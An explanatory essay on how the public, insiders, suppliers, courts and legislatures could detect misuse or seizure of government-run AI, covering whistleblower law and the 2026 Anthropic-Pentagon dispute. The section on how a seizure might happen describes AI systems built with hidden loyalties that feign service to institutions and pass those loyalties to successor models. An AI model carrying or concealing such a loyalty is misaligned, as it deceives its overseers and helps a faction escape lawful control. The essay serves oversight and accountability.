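# How misuse of government-controlled AI could be detected by the public and oversight bodies

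## What counts as misuse of government AI, and how could anyone notice?

Governments now use artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from recognising faces to finding possible military targets. In the United States, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security run facial recognition and social media monitoring programmes (Patel, 2025, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*). The Department of Defense uses computer vision to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity, according to Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Officials who direct such systems could also use them illegally. Legislators, judges, journalists and voters would want to know if that happened, but most of them cannot see the systems at all.

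*Government-controlled AI* means an AI system that a state owns, runs or directs. This includes a company's model that an agency uses under contract, even if the company keeps the software on its own servers. *Misuse* means using such a system unlawfully, beyond the user's authority, or for an official's private or partisan ends. *Seizure* is the extreme case, in which a person or small group, without lawful authority, takes control of the system or uses it to take or keep state power.

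Three invented examples illustrate different kinds of misuse. An analyst at an interior ministry is authorised to search travel and phone records in terrorism cases. As a favour to a minister's aide, he asks the system for everyone who has criticised the minister and been abroad this year. He has valid permissions, but the search is misuse because its purpose is partisan. In the second example, a border agency buys a face-matching system for ports of entry and then uses it on footage of street demonstrations. Nobody at the agency gains personally, but the agency has exceeded its mandate. The third is a seizure of control, in which a faction of officers changes the command credentials of a drone fleet so that the faction controls the drones and the defence ministry no longer can.

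A model's error is not misuse by itself. If the system flags an innocent traveller and an officer acts on the flag in good faith, the government has an accuracy problem, perhaps a serious one, that involves different evidence and remedies. Misuse is harder to recognise when each action looks lawful on its own. Governments often hold powers that they lack the staff to use in full, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a risk analysis by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that cheap AI labour could let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. Each inspection or tax audit might survive a legal challenge, because the misuse lies in the choice of targets, which nobody can see from a single file.

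No seizure of a state AI system is publicly known, but older abuses of secret power, which did not involve AI, offer a comparison. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) describes one of the best documented. From 1956 to 1971, under a programme code-named Cointelpro, FBI agents ran smear campaigns against civil rights activists, opponents of the Vietnam War, white supremacists and others. The FBI used real authority for purposes that nobody had lawfully given it.

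### How a seizure might happen

In an April 2025 analysis, Forethought describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems that existed then. Forethought labels its scenarios illustrative and reports no actual cases.

One route to misuse is AI that is loyal to leaders. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replaced them could obey a single person. A head of state might push for this openly, arguing that he is commander-in-chief, and a war or other emergency would make it easier to rush the systems into use.

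Another form of misuse is hidden loyalty, in which someone, most likely a senior executive at the developer, has a system trained to appear to serve the institution while advancing that person's own ends. If the system then helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them, and a military could eventually buy a product that has it.

The last route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. This does not require the army to have deployed any AI. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this possibility in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that develop them, and they warn that a group there could accumulate power undetected. They concede that very little public information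 exists on how companies use AI internally, so their warning rests more on incentives than on observed conduct.

The routes would leave different evidence. A command structure that favours one person can be openly visible in a contract or in the document that sets out how a model should behave, and the difficulty is then objecting in time. A hidden loyalty would be in the training data, code and the model's internal parameters, where only a skilled auditor with deep access has much chance of finding it. Forethought judged in 2025 that nobody could easily add one to a prominent system without being noticed, because the work took many people and researchers had only managed to train basic deceptions. It expects both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over AI research. Exclusive access would show up in permissions and in who is using computing time.

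The danger of misuse depends a good deal on how far one group gets ahead of everyone else. Forethought says the danger is significantly higher with a single leading project, partly because nobody outside it could check its work. With several projects of similar strength, outside experts would at least have tools as good as the ones they were examining.

### Detection as a chain

Outsiders learn of misuse only if it leaves a trace and someone with access sees the trace and recognises it. That person must then be able to tell a body with the power to demand more information, such as a court, a legislative committee or an inspector general (in the United States, an official who audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress). Finally, that body must be able to prove the finding and act on it.

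In the earlier example, the analyst's search leaves an entry in a usage log, which records who asked the system to do what. A colleague on the same shift notices the minister's name in the query. She knows of a watchdog that is allowed to receive secret material, and she reports the search to it. The watchdog copies the log before anyone can delete it, compares the query with the analyst's list of open cases, finds no terrorism case that fits and refers the matter to a prosecutor.

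The chain fails if any one link breaks. If the ministry keeps no log, the colleague has no evidence to support her account. If only the aide's friends can read the log, nobody acts on the entry for years. If the law forbids her to discuss the system with anyone outside the ministry, the watchdog never hears of the misuse. And if the watchdog can send its findings only to the minister, there are no consequences, even if everyone in the ministry knows what happened.

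The chain fails if any link fails, so modest weaknesses compound quickly. If, for illustration, each of the four links holds four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). With three such chains, at least one would hold in roughly 79 per cent of cases (1 − 0.59³), but only if the chains fail independently. Often they won't, because a single decision to classify a programme can shut out the press, the courts and most of the legislature together.

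American intelligence history has examples of such breaks. In 1973, Johnson reports, the director of central intelligence tried to give John Stennis, a leading Senate overseer, a full account of the CIA's operations abroad. Stennis stopped him, saying "I don't want to know!" The trace existed and Stennis had access to it, but he chose not to look. In the 1980s, members of the National Security Council staff set up a secret organisation, "The Enterprise", to run privately financed covert operations in Nicaragua that Congress had tried to curb. Leaders of the intelligence committees heard rumours and met the people responsible, who denied that the organisation existed. A newspaper in the Middle East broke the story in 1986.

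Misuse of government AI can leave traces in people's memories, records and spending. Whoever gives the order, types the query or watches the result can later describe it, although automation may leave fewer such witnesses. Records include logs, emails, contracts and legal opinions. The Senate panel that examined Cointelpro learned about the smear campaigns from the FBI's own documents. Spending can be a sign of misuse when an agency pays for licences or computing time that no approved programme explains.

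Victims see effects, such as a refused visa or a sudden tax audit, but rarely the cause. A person whose name has only been added to a list may see nothing. A supplier that adapts a model for an agency knows what it changed, and one that hosts the model may be able to see how heavily the agency uses it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Someone still has to look for the traces. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984, quoted in Johnson) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can do this. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, looking for violations and hoping that its scrutiny will discourage them. In *fire-alarm* oversight, Congress sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals and seek a remedy.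 McCubbins and Schwartz compare this to putting alarm boxes on street corners and sending a fire engine when one rings.

McCubbins and Schwartz found that alarms were more prominent than patrols. Johnson also cites later data from Joel Aberbach that suggest more patrolling in subsequent Congresses, at least in domestic policy. In a patrol, overseers look for misuse themselves, so they can find it even when no victim suspects anything, but they see only the sample they pick. An alarm can come from anywhere, but only if an outsider has already seen a trace of the misuse and dares to report it.

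Alarms can work even on secret agencies. Between October and December 1974, the *New York Times* published articles alleging that the CIA had spied inside the United States. Government investigators took up the charges in January 1975. By Johnson's account, they found illegal mail opening and wiretaps, plots to assassinate foreign leaders, and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. The investigators responded within weeks, but the conduct they uncovered had gone on for much longer.

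Such alarms are rare in intelligence work, though, because few people are in a position to raise them. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon (2008) in an interview for *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* that "intelligence is a black box". It lacks the journalists, interest groups and academics who follow almost every other federal activity. Grossman and Simon add that members of Congress want re-election, and that correcting a public failure wins votes while careful work behind closed doors does not.

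Patrols also have weaknesses. Mary Sturtevant, then on the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described them in a 1992 article excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013). About a dozen full-time budget staff across both chambers reviewed the work of tens of thousands of people, and they relied on the agencies under review for information. The budget process led them to focus on new projects, while continuing programmes went largely unexamined. Staff numbers have surely changed since then, but the focus on new projects matters for AI because an old surveillance programme that acquires an AI tool without asking for new money would go largely unexamined. Zegart, writing ten years after the September 11 attacks, attributed much of the problem to Congress's own limited expertise and weak control over intelligence budgets.

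Closed hearings still have some value because legislators can use them to shame an official in private, which Grossman and Simon consider a strong deterrent. But the official controls the answers. Grossman and Simon quote Mike DeWine, a former senator, who said that agencies answer what legislators ask, "but you have to ask the right questions".

### The double black box

AI makes it harder to know which questions to ask. Deeks calls the result a *double black box*. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast episode about her book of that name, describes the outer box as the traditional secrecy around national security and the inner box as the AI, whose workings users and even programmers generally cannot understand. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), an account of a talk Deeks gave in spring 2026, describes American national security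 operations as increasingly adopting advanced AI.

Overseers who patrol for misuse can no longer count on a security clearance to let them understand what they see. According to Patel's review of Deeks's book, government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a model, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether intelligence officers used AI to produce an important report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel also sees a problem with Deeks's proposal to require the executive to report its AI uses to Congress. Existing reporting rules for war and covert action assume separate, identifiable acts, but a system that supports battlefield command may run continuously.

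Alarms raised by affected people and insiders also become less reliable. A person affected by a secret decision has no reason to suspect that AI was involved. An insider may notice that a system keeps flagging one political group but be unable to tell whether someone ordered this or the training data caused it.

In her Just Security essay, Deeks worries that governments go wrong in secret, through sloppiness and groupthink as much as malice. Her argument therefore covers much more than misuse. For misuse, the two boxes are not equally important. Anyone could read the analyst's query about the minister's critics without understanding a neural network, but the outer box, ordinary secrecy, keeps it hidden. The inner box matters most where someone has built a hidden loyalty into the model, or where an official under questioning blames the machine for his own choice. Deeks expects AI to make fault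 harder to assign, which a guilty official could exploit.

*Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks 2020) already describes the usual checks on secret work (congressional committees, courts, and leakers or whistleblowers) as limited. Deeks looks for help from others who hold some of the secrets, and in her later essay she names foreign allies, states and cities, and technology companies. She accepts that these partners have influence only while the executive needs their cooperation. Patel doubts that AI companies will use their influence, given how hard they have pushed for AI in national security. Her doubt seems well founded about companies' general willingness to confront the government, but a supplier's staff might well balk at a single flagrant request.

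### The case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to hide much of this work. A smuggler who learns which travel patterns a screening model flags will change his route. A foreign army that knows what a targeting system fails to recognise will paint its vehicles to avoid detection. Usage logs contain the names of suspects, many of them innocent, so publishing the analyst's log to expose him would harm the people he searched for.

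Forethought worries about coups but accepts that developers and governments cannot publish everything. Where disclosure would endanger national security, help others misuse the technology or give away intellectual property, it wants the full information to go to a wider circle of trusted people: employees of the AI project, executive officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The public would get redacted versions. Adding people to that circle makes a plot harder to hide but a leak more likely, and there is no formula for how large the circle should be.

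Past practice suggests that governments can release more than they first claim. The US Congress has required a declassification review of certain decisions by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some national security surveillance. Patel notes that the resulting redacted opinions have shown the public how certain surveillance programmes operate and whether agencies obeyed the court's orders. There are good reasons to keep information from adversaries and the general public, but they don't justify hiding the analyst's query from an inspector who holds the right clearance.

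### The channels compared

The table lists the main ways misuse could come to light. The speeds are rough judgements based on how these institutions normally work.

| Channel | What it can see | What triggers it | Usual speed | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Orders, queries and results at first hand | Conscience or a grievance | Days to years | Secrecy law and fear of reprisal |
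| Suppliers | Changes to the model, contract terms, sometimes usage | An odd request or a breach of terms | Days to months | Commercial interest; no view into classified networks |
| Journalists and the public | Leaks, contracts, visible effects | A source or a victim | Weeks to years | Classification |
| Legislatures | Briefings, budgets, documents they demand | Press reports, tips, the budget cycle | Weeks to years | Reliance on agencies for information; party loyalty |
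| Inspectors general and auditors | Internal records and staff | A complaint or an audit plan | Months to years | Denied access, dismissal, thin technical staff |
| Courts | Evidence that parties bring or judges order | A lawsuit, prosecution or warrant request | Days for urgent orders, otherwise months to years | Victims who do not know they have a case; secrecy claims |
| Elections | Whatever other channels have made public | The calendar | Up to a full term | Voters' dependence on earlier disclosure |

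## Who on the inside would know, and could they speak?

The ministry analyst's colleague, a system administrator or a supervisor could notice his search for the minister's critics. The administrator can read the log, and the supervisor may wonder why a terrorism analyst is spending an afternoon on journalists. Each of them has to decide whether what they saw looks bad enough to risk their career by reporting it.

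Insiders have exposed many of the best-known government secrets. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses three American cases, none involving AI, to build a mathematical model of how long secrets last. An insider was the source in all three. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed mass surveillance of communications by the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed a Public Health Service study that had left black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis long after penicillin could have cured them. In 1998, Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's laboratory, exposed its unsound forensic tests.

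Participants in a secret program already know it exists and can often name the document that proves it, whereas outsiders usually have to guess that there is a secret before they can look for it. Outsiders do occasionally succeed without a participant's help. Cointelpro first came to light through files that burglars stole from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971.

### How long a secret lasts

In Grimes's model, N people know a secret and each has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by accident. One leak is enough to expose it. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats that figure as a constant yearly rate of exposure, which gives the probability L that the secret is out after t years:

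L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The formula covers only leaks from within. Discovery by outside investigators would add to the risk.

Grimes estimated p by working backwards from the three cases. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, then solved the equation for p. For the NSA he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 and a period of six years, which gives about 4.09 in a million per person per year. The syphilis study, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gives 4.20 in a million. The FBI laboratory, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times the NSA figure. Grimes used the lowest of these in his main calculations to favor the conspirators.

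The choice matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to a secret kept for ten years.

| People who know | Chance of exposure, lowest p (4.09 in a million) | Chance of exposure, highest p (245 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 51% |

The original paper contained a mathematical error, but it does not affect these figures. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) explains that the formula holds when the number of insiders stays constant. If the number changes, the yearly rates have to be added up over the whole period (t(1 − (1 − p)^N) becomes an integral over time). The original also implied that the chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, but in the corrected version it can only rise or level off.

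A better reason to distrust the exact percentages is that the lowest p comes from the NSA case itself, so the model is bound to give 30,000 insiders an even chance of exposure after six years. Grimes also concedes that far fewer NSA employees would have known about the programme. If only 3,000 did, p would be ten times higher, and the ten-year chance of exposure for 3,000 insiders would be 68 per cent instead of 11.

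All three cases are also secrets that came out. Grimes accepts that this could make his estimate of p too high, though he thinks his generous counts of the people involved more than compensate. Nobody can settle this, because secrets that are still kept are missing from the data.

The model also assumes that leaks are independent. Grimes kept this assumption when he restated the model in 2021 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. But colleagues influence one another. A prosecution can frighten an office into silence, and a published document can encourage others to come forward. Motives also differ. A clerk who dislikes the minister has less to lose than an officer who will go to prison if the plot fails. A leader who recruits only loyalists makes everyone involved less likely to leak.

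One leak is also not always enough. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. The formula also caps the rate at one exposure a year, so it never gives more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, even if the whole country knows the secret. That makes it a poor guide to anything that happens in weeks. Despite these limits, it still holds that a secret lasts longer when fewer people know it, other things being equal.

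### What automation changes

If AI takes over the work of officials, there will be fewer witnesses to misuse, which will make it harder to detect. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that replacing officials would remove the friction through which large bureaucracies have held leaders back.

Suppose a security service employs 300 analysts and translators to read activists' messages, then replaces them with an AI system run by ten people. With Grimes's lowest value for p, the chance that an insider exposes the operation within ten years falls from 1.2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. The service can also choose ten people much more carefully than 300, so p may fall too.

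This comparison overstates the effect in one respect, because N includes everyone who knows a secret, even after they leave. The 290 who lost their jobs remember what they read, and some of them will be angry. Automating an existing programme therefore removes witnesses only slowly. A programme that uses AI from its first day is more worrying, because it never has such witnesses.

AI also needs new workers to install the model, connect it to the data, test it and keep the servers running. These people may know very little about how it is used, much as a telephone engineer can maintain a line without hearing the calls. But an administrator with access to the logs might see in an afternoon what 300 analysts each knew only a fraction of. Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically. A system might even be designed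 to report misuse itself. So there can be more evidence of misuse even as fewer people are in a position to come forward.

The loss of witnesses seems likely to come by default, while independent access to the records requires someone to insist on it.

### What Snowden could reach

Snowden's case shows how much a single technical insider can reveal. In 2013 he was 29 and working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA site in Hawaii. He had also worked as a system administrator, which gave him access to files far beyond any one analyst's assignments. Officials later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents.

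On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The records showed who had called whom and for how long, but not what they said. Reports followed a day later about PRISM, through which the NSA obtained data from American internet companies.

Snowden said he had raised his worries with colleagues and superiors without result. The NSA disputed this and released a single email in which he had asked a legal question. Snowden also cited Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained through official channels, later spoken to a reporter and been charged under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors dropped those charges in 2011 in exchange for a guilty plea to a minor offence. As a contractor, Snowden would have had even less protection than Drake.

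A complaint to Congress might have achieved little, because the intelligence committees already knew about the bulk collection of call records, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had repeatedly approved it. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned publicly that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining it. The officials involved believed they had legal authority, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year. Lawful channels work much better when an official has hidden something from the overseers than when the overseers have accepted it.

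The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act in June 2013, and he has lived in Russia ever since. His critics mainly object that he harmed national security. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said he had caused tremendous damage, and that most of the documents he took concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes unrelated to individual privacy. The public cannot check the claim about damage, since the evidence for it is largely secret. The criticism that he took so much unrelated material is serious even if the damage was small, because someone who copies files in bulk leaves other people to decide which ones are safe to publish. The Verizon order alone was enough to start the lawsuit that led to the 2015 ruling.

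In response, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said in August 2013 that the agency planned to cut its system administrators by about 90 per cent and give much of their work to machines. He had a legitimate reason, since every administrator with wide access is a security risk, but the cut would also remove people who could notice misuse.

### The lawful route for American intelligence staff

Suppose the analyst's colleague worked at the NSA and wanted to stay within the law. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and later amendments give her a route to Congress:

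1. She takes the matter to her agency's inspector general, or to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, as an "urgent concern". This legal term covers a serious or flagrant abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, as well as a false statement to Congress about one. It excludes disagreements about policy.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
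3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or to the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies. That official has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, she may contact the committees herself. She must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and obtain instructions on how to do so securely.

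A credible complaint is supposed to reach Congress within three weeks, but it first passes through the office of an official who may be implicated, or who may owe his job to someone who is. An agency could also use the definition of a reportable concern as an excuse, by describing a list of targets drawn mostly from the opposition as a choice of priorities, and therefore as policy.

A 2019 complaint unrelated to AI shows how an official complaint can stall. On 12 August an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Two weeks later, Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, did not forward it. The Justice Department had advised that it fell outside the statute because the president's conduct was not an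 intelligence activity under the director's authority.

Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, but not what it contained. The committees received it on 25 September, after a public outcry and 44 days after the officer had filed it. The route worked only because an inspector general was willing to tell Congress about a complaint it had not received. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

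Despite its name, the 1998 law originally contained no protection against reprisal. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains, but does not cover the main intelligence agencies. A presidential directive in 2012 and a statute in 2014 partly filled the gap by forbidding agencies to punish intelligence staff, or take away their security clearances, for lawful disclosures to inspectors general or the intelligence committees. Congress extended these protections to contractors only in 2018.

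The executive branch still largely enforces whistleblower protections itself. An employee who loses her clearance can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the decision, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, and she cannot rely on a jury to give her the job back. None of these rules protects her if she gives classified information to a journalist, and American courts have not accepted a public interest defence to Espionage Act charges.

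Forethought wants reforms that would let national security whistleblowers talk to Congress. They already have a route, but the agency head handles the complaint first, so the useful change would be to let them go to the committees directly.

Unlike the United States, Canada gives intelligence staff a public-interest defence for disclosing secrets. The defence is in Canada's secrecy law, originally the Security of Information Act, and covers people permanently bound to secrecy. To use it, an insider must reasonably believe that someone acting for the government has committed an offence or is about to. She must normally raise the matter first with the head of her department or the deputy attorney general, and then with an independent review body, now the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency. If neither responds within a reasonable time, she may make the information public and argue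 in court that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. She can skip the earlier steps only if disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

The defence discourages officials from stalling, because if they sit on a complaint, they risk the insider lawfully publishing it. Using it is still frightening, because the insider has to prove her case after she has spoken and could go to prison if she has misjudged it. The defence also covers only disclosures about offences, so it might not protect someone who reveals a biased choice of tax audits if each audit was lawful on its own.

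### Two bills in Congress

Staff at AI companies have a different problem, because the danger they see may not break any law yet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected only reports of illegal conduct. An engineer who suspected that a colleague was training a hidden loyalty into a model for the army could face the same difficulty.

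In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill's definition of an "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has occurred.

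The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of employers "engaged in commerce" or in activities affecting it. That wording fits an engineer at a company that adapts a model for the army. It does not mention federal agencies, so an analyst employed by the army would probably have to rely on existing law. The bill would protect the engineer if she reported to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but not if she reported to a journalist. It also covers only "lawful" acts, so it would not protect her if she showed classified files to someone without clearance.

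Its remedies are much stronger than those available to intelligence staff. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay and compensation for her losses. No employment contract could waive these rights. She would still have to show that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, which can be difficult. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have little way to tell who is right.

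The HALO Act is aimed at the military. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Besides the bill's record-keeping duties for weapons, Section 8 of the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026) would direct the secretary of defense to update whistleblower protections as he "considers appropriate", in line with four existing laws. That wording is more modest than the report in MeriTalk, a trade publication, that the bill would establish protections for personnel who report AI misuse.

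The section covers everyone who develops, assesses, deploys, operates or uses AI in a national security system or for other military or intelligence purposes. Its reach within the Defense Department is wide, since the existing laws it cites deal with service members, civil servants, intelligence staff and defence contractors. The NSA would fall under it because it belongs to the department. The CIA does not, and the secretary has no authority over its complaint procedures. Personnel could report threats to civil liberties, privacy or safety, as well as breaches of the Act. The Act would prohibit the department from using AI to profile people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, so an NSA analyst who used AI to search for a politician's critics could be breaking it, and a colleague would have a clear ground for reporting him.

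The section is less clear about what happens after a report. It sends concerns to "relevant oversight officials" without naming Congress, and it creates no new right to sue. It requires confidential reporting and, where appropriate, anonymous complaints, but provides that confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct", including violations of law. Read literally, this would strip confidentiality from reports of the worst misuse. The drafters may have meant only that whistleblowers cannot hide their own misconduct. If so, they should make that explicit, because frightened employees will not risk their careers on the more favorable interpretation.

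*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's note on a separate proposal that combines incident reporting with whistleblower protections, warns that defence contractors may become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. This is plausible, but a supplier that withholds a model because it fears what its staff might report gives the government a reason to look more closely.

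Grassley's bill has attracted more support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026, according to Legal 500, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

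Both bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which should improve Schiff's chances of a hearing. Any new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

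## What can the companies that supply the AI see and disclose?

Governments often rent AI from private companies, which may therefore hold some of the evidence of how officials use it. How much they hold depends mainly on where the model runs and what the contract lets them keep. If the interior ministry's analyst used a commercial model to search for the minister's critics, the supplier might have a full copy of his request or might not know that he made one.

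### What a supplier can see

If the supplier runs the model in its own cloud and keeps logs, it has the analyst's prompt, the answer, the account he used and the time. OpenAI, for example, has by default kept prompts and outputs from its developer service for up to 30 days to check them for abuse, mostly using software.

The company could still miss the analyst, because it does not know which searches he is authorised to make, and a list of people who criticised a minister and went abroad might look like ordinary police work. Suppliers can detect misuse more easily when a request reveals its purpose. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently run from China, whose users were working on a tool to monitor protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool's reports went to Chinese security services, with which OpenAI had no contract to lose.

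American law limits what the company can disclose. The Stored Communications Act generally bars firms that provide communications or computing services to the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' communications, though how far it covers prompts to an AI model is unsettled. Its exceptions, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life, mostly let the firm tell the government, which is little help if the government is misusing the system. The Act places fewer restrictions on disclosing dates and volumes of use, but the company's contract may still prevent it. A standard clause in US defence contracts bars the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the work without approval.

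The company could still suspend the account, if its terms allow, or go to the agency's inspector general, though the inspector general is arguably part of the customer. Federal contractors must tell an inspector general about certain crimes, such as fraud and bribery, committed by their own staff, agents or subcontractors, but they have no comparable duty to report a customer who misuses the product.

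Under *zero data retention*, the supplier processes the prompt, returns the answer and keeps neither. Agencies have good reason to want this, since a thief who breaks into the supplier's systems cannot steal prompts that were never stored. The supplier still has billing records, so it might notice that the ministry's use tripled in the month before an election. Some contracts also let it run automated checks as a prompt passes through. The same disclosure rules apply, but the supplier has little to disclose beyond totals and invoices, and a court order would not recover the prompts. When a New York court told OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chat records for a copyright case, OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had stored nothing of theirs. The only full record of the analyst's search would be the ministry's own log, if it kept one.

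On a classified government network, the supplier may see nothing. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes one such arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security agencies. Anthropic delivers the model to the military or its main contractor and then cannot read prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software on the system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores either. Its limits on use are therefore promises that it has no technical means of enforcing. An inspector general could ask for the scores, though, so they may still be useful for oversight.

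Supplier staff who hold security clearances and work alongside the users may learn more, but they can lawfully report it only through the official channels for classified complaints. The company can usually discuss its unclassified policies and its reasons for turning down a contract.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic did so in February 2026, and the dispute that followed made public an unusual amount of detail about a military AI contract. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By Lin's account, Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

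In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let him exclude it from military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

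Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (Huamani, 2026).

On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers similar risks from "any person", a difference in wording that later proved decisive. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum against Anthropic, was still negotiating with the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, he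 emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. The FASCSA designation was before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the department obtained AI during a war.

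Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public, had punished it without a fair process, and had interpreted section 3252 too broadly. She wrote that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, and that the government had since backed away from the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use.

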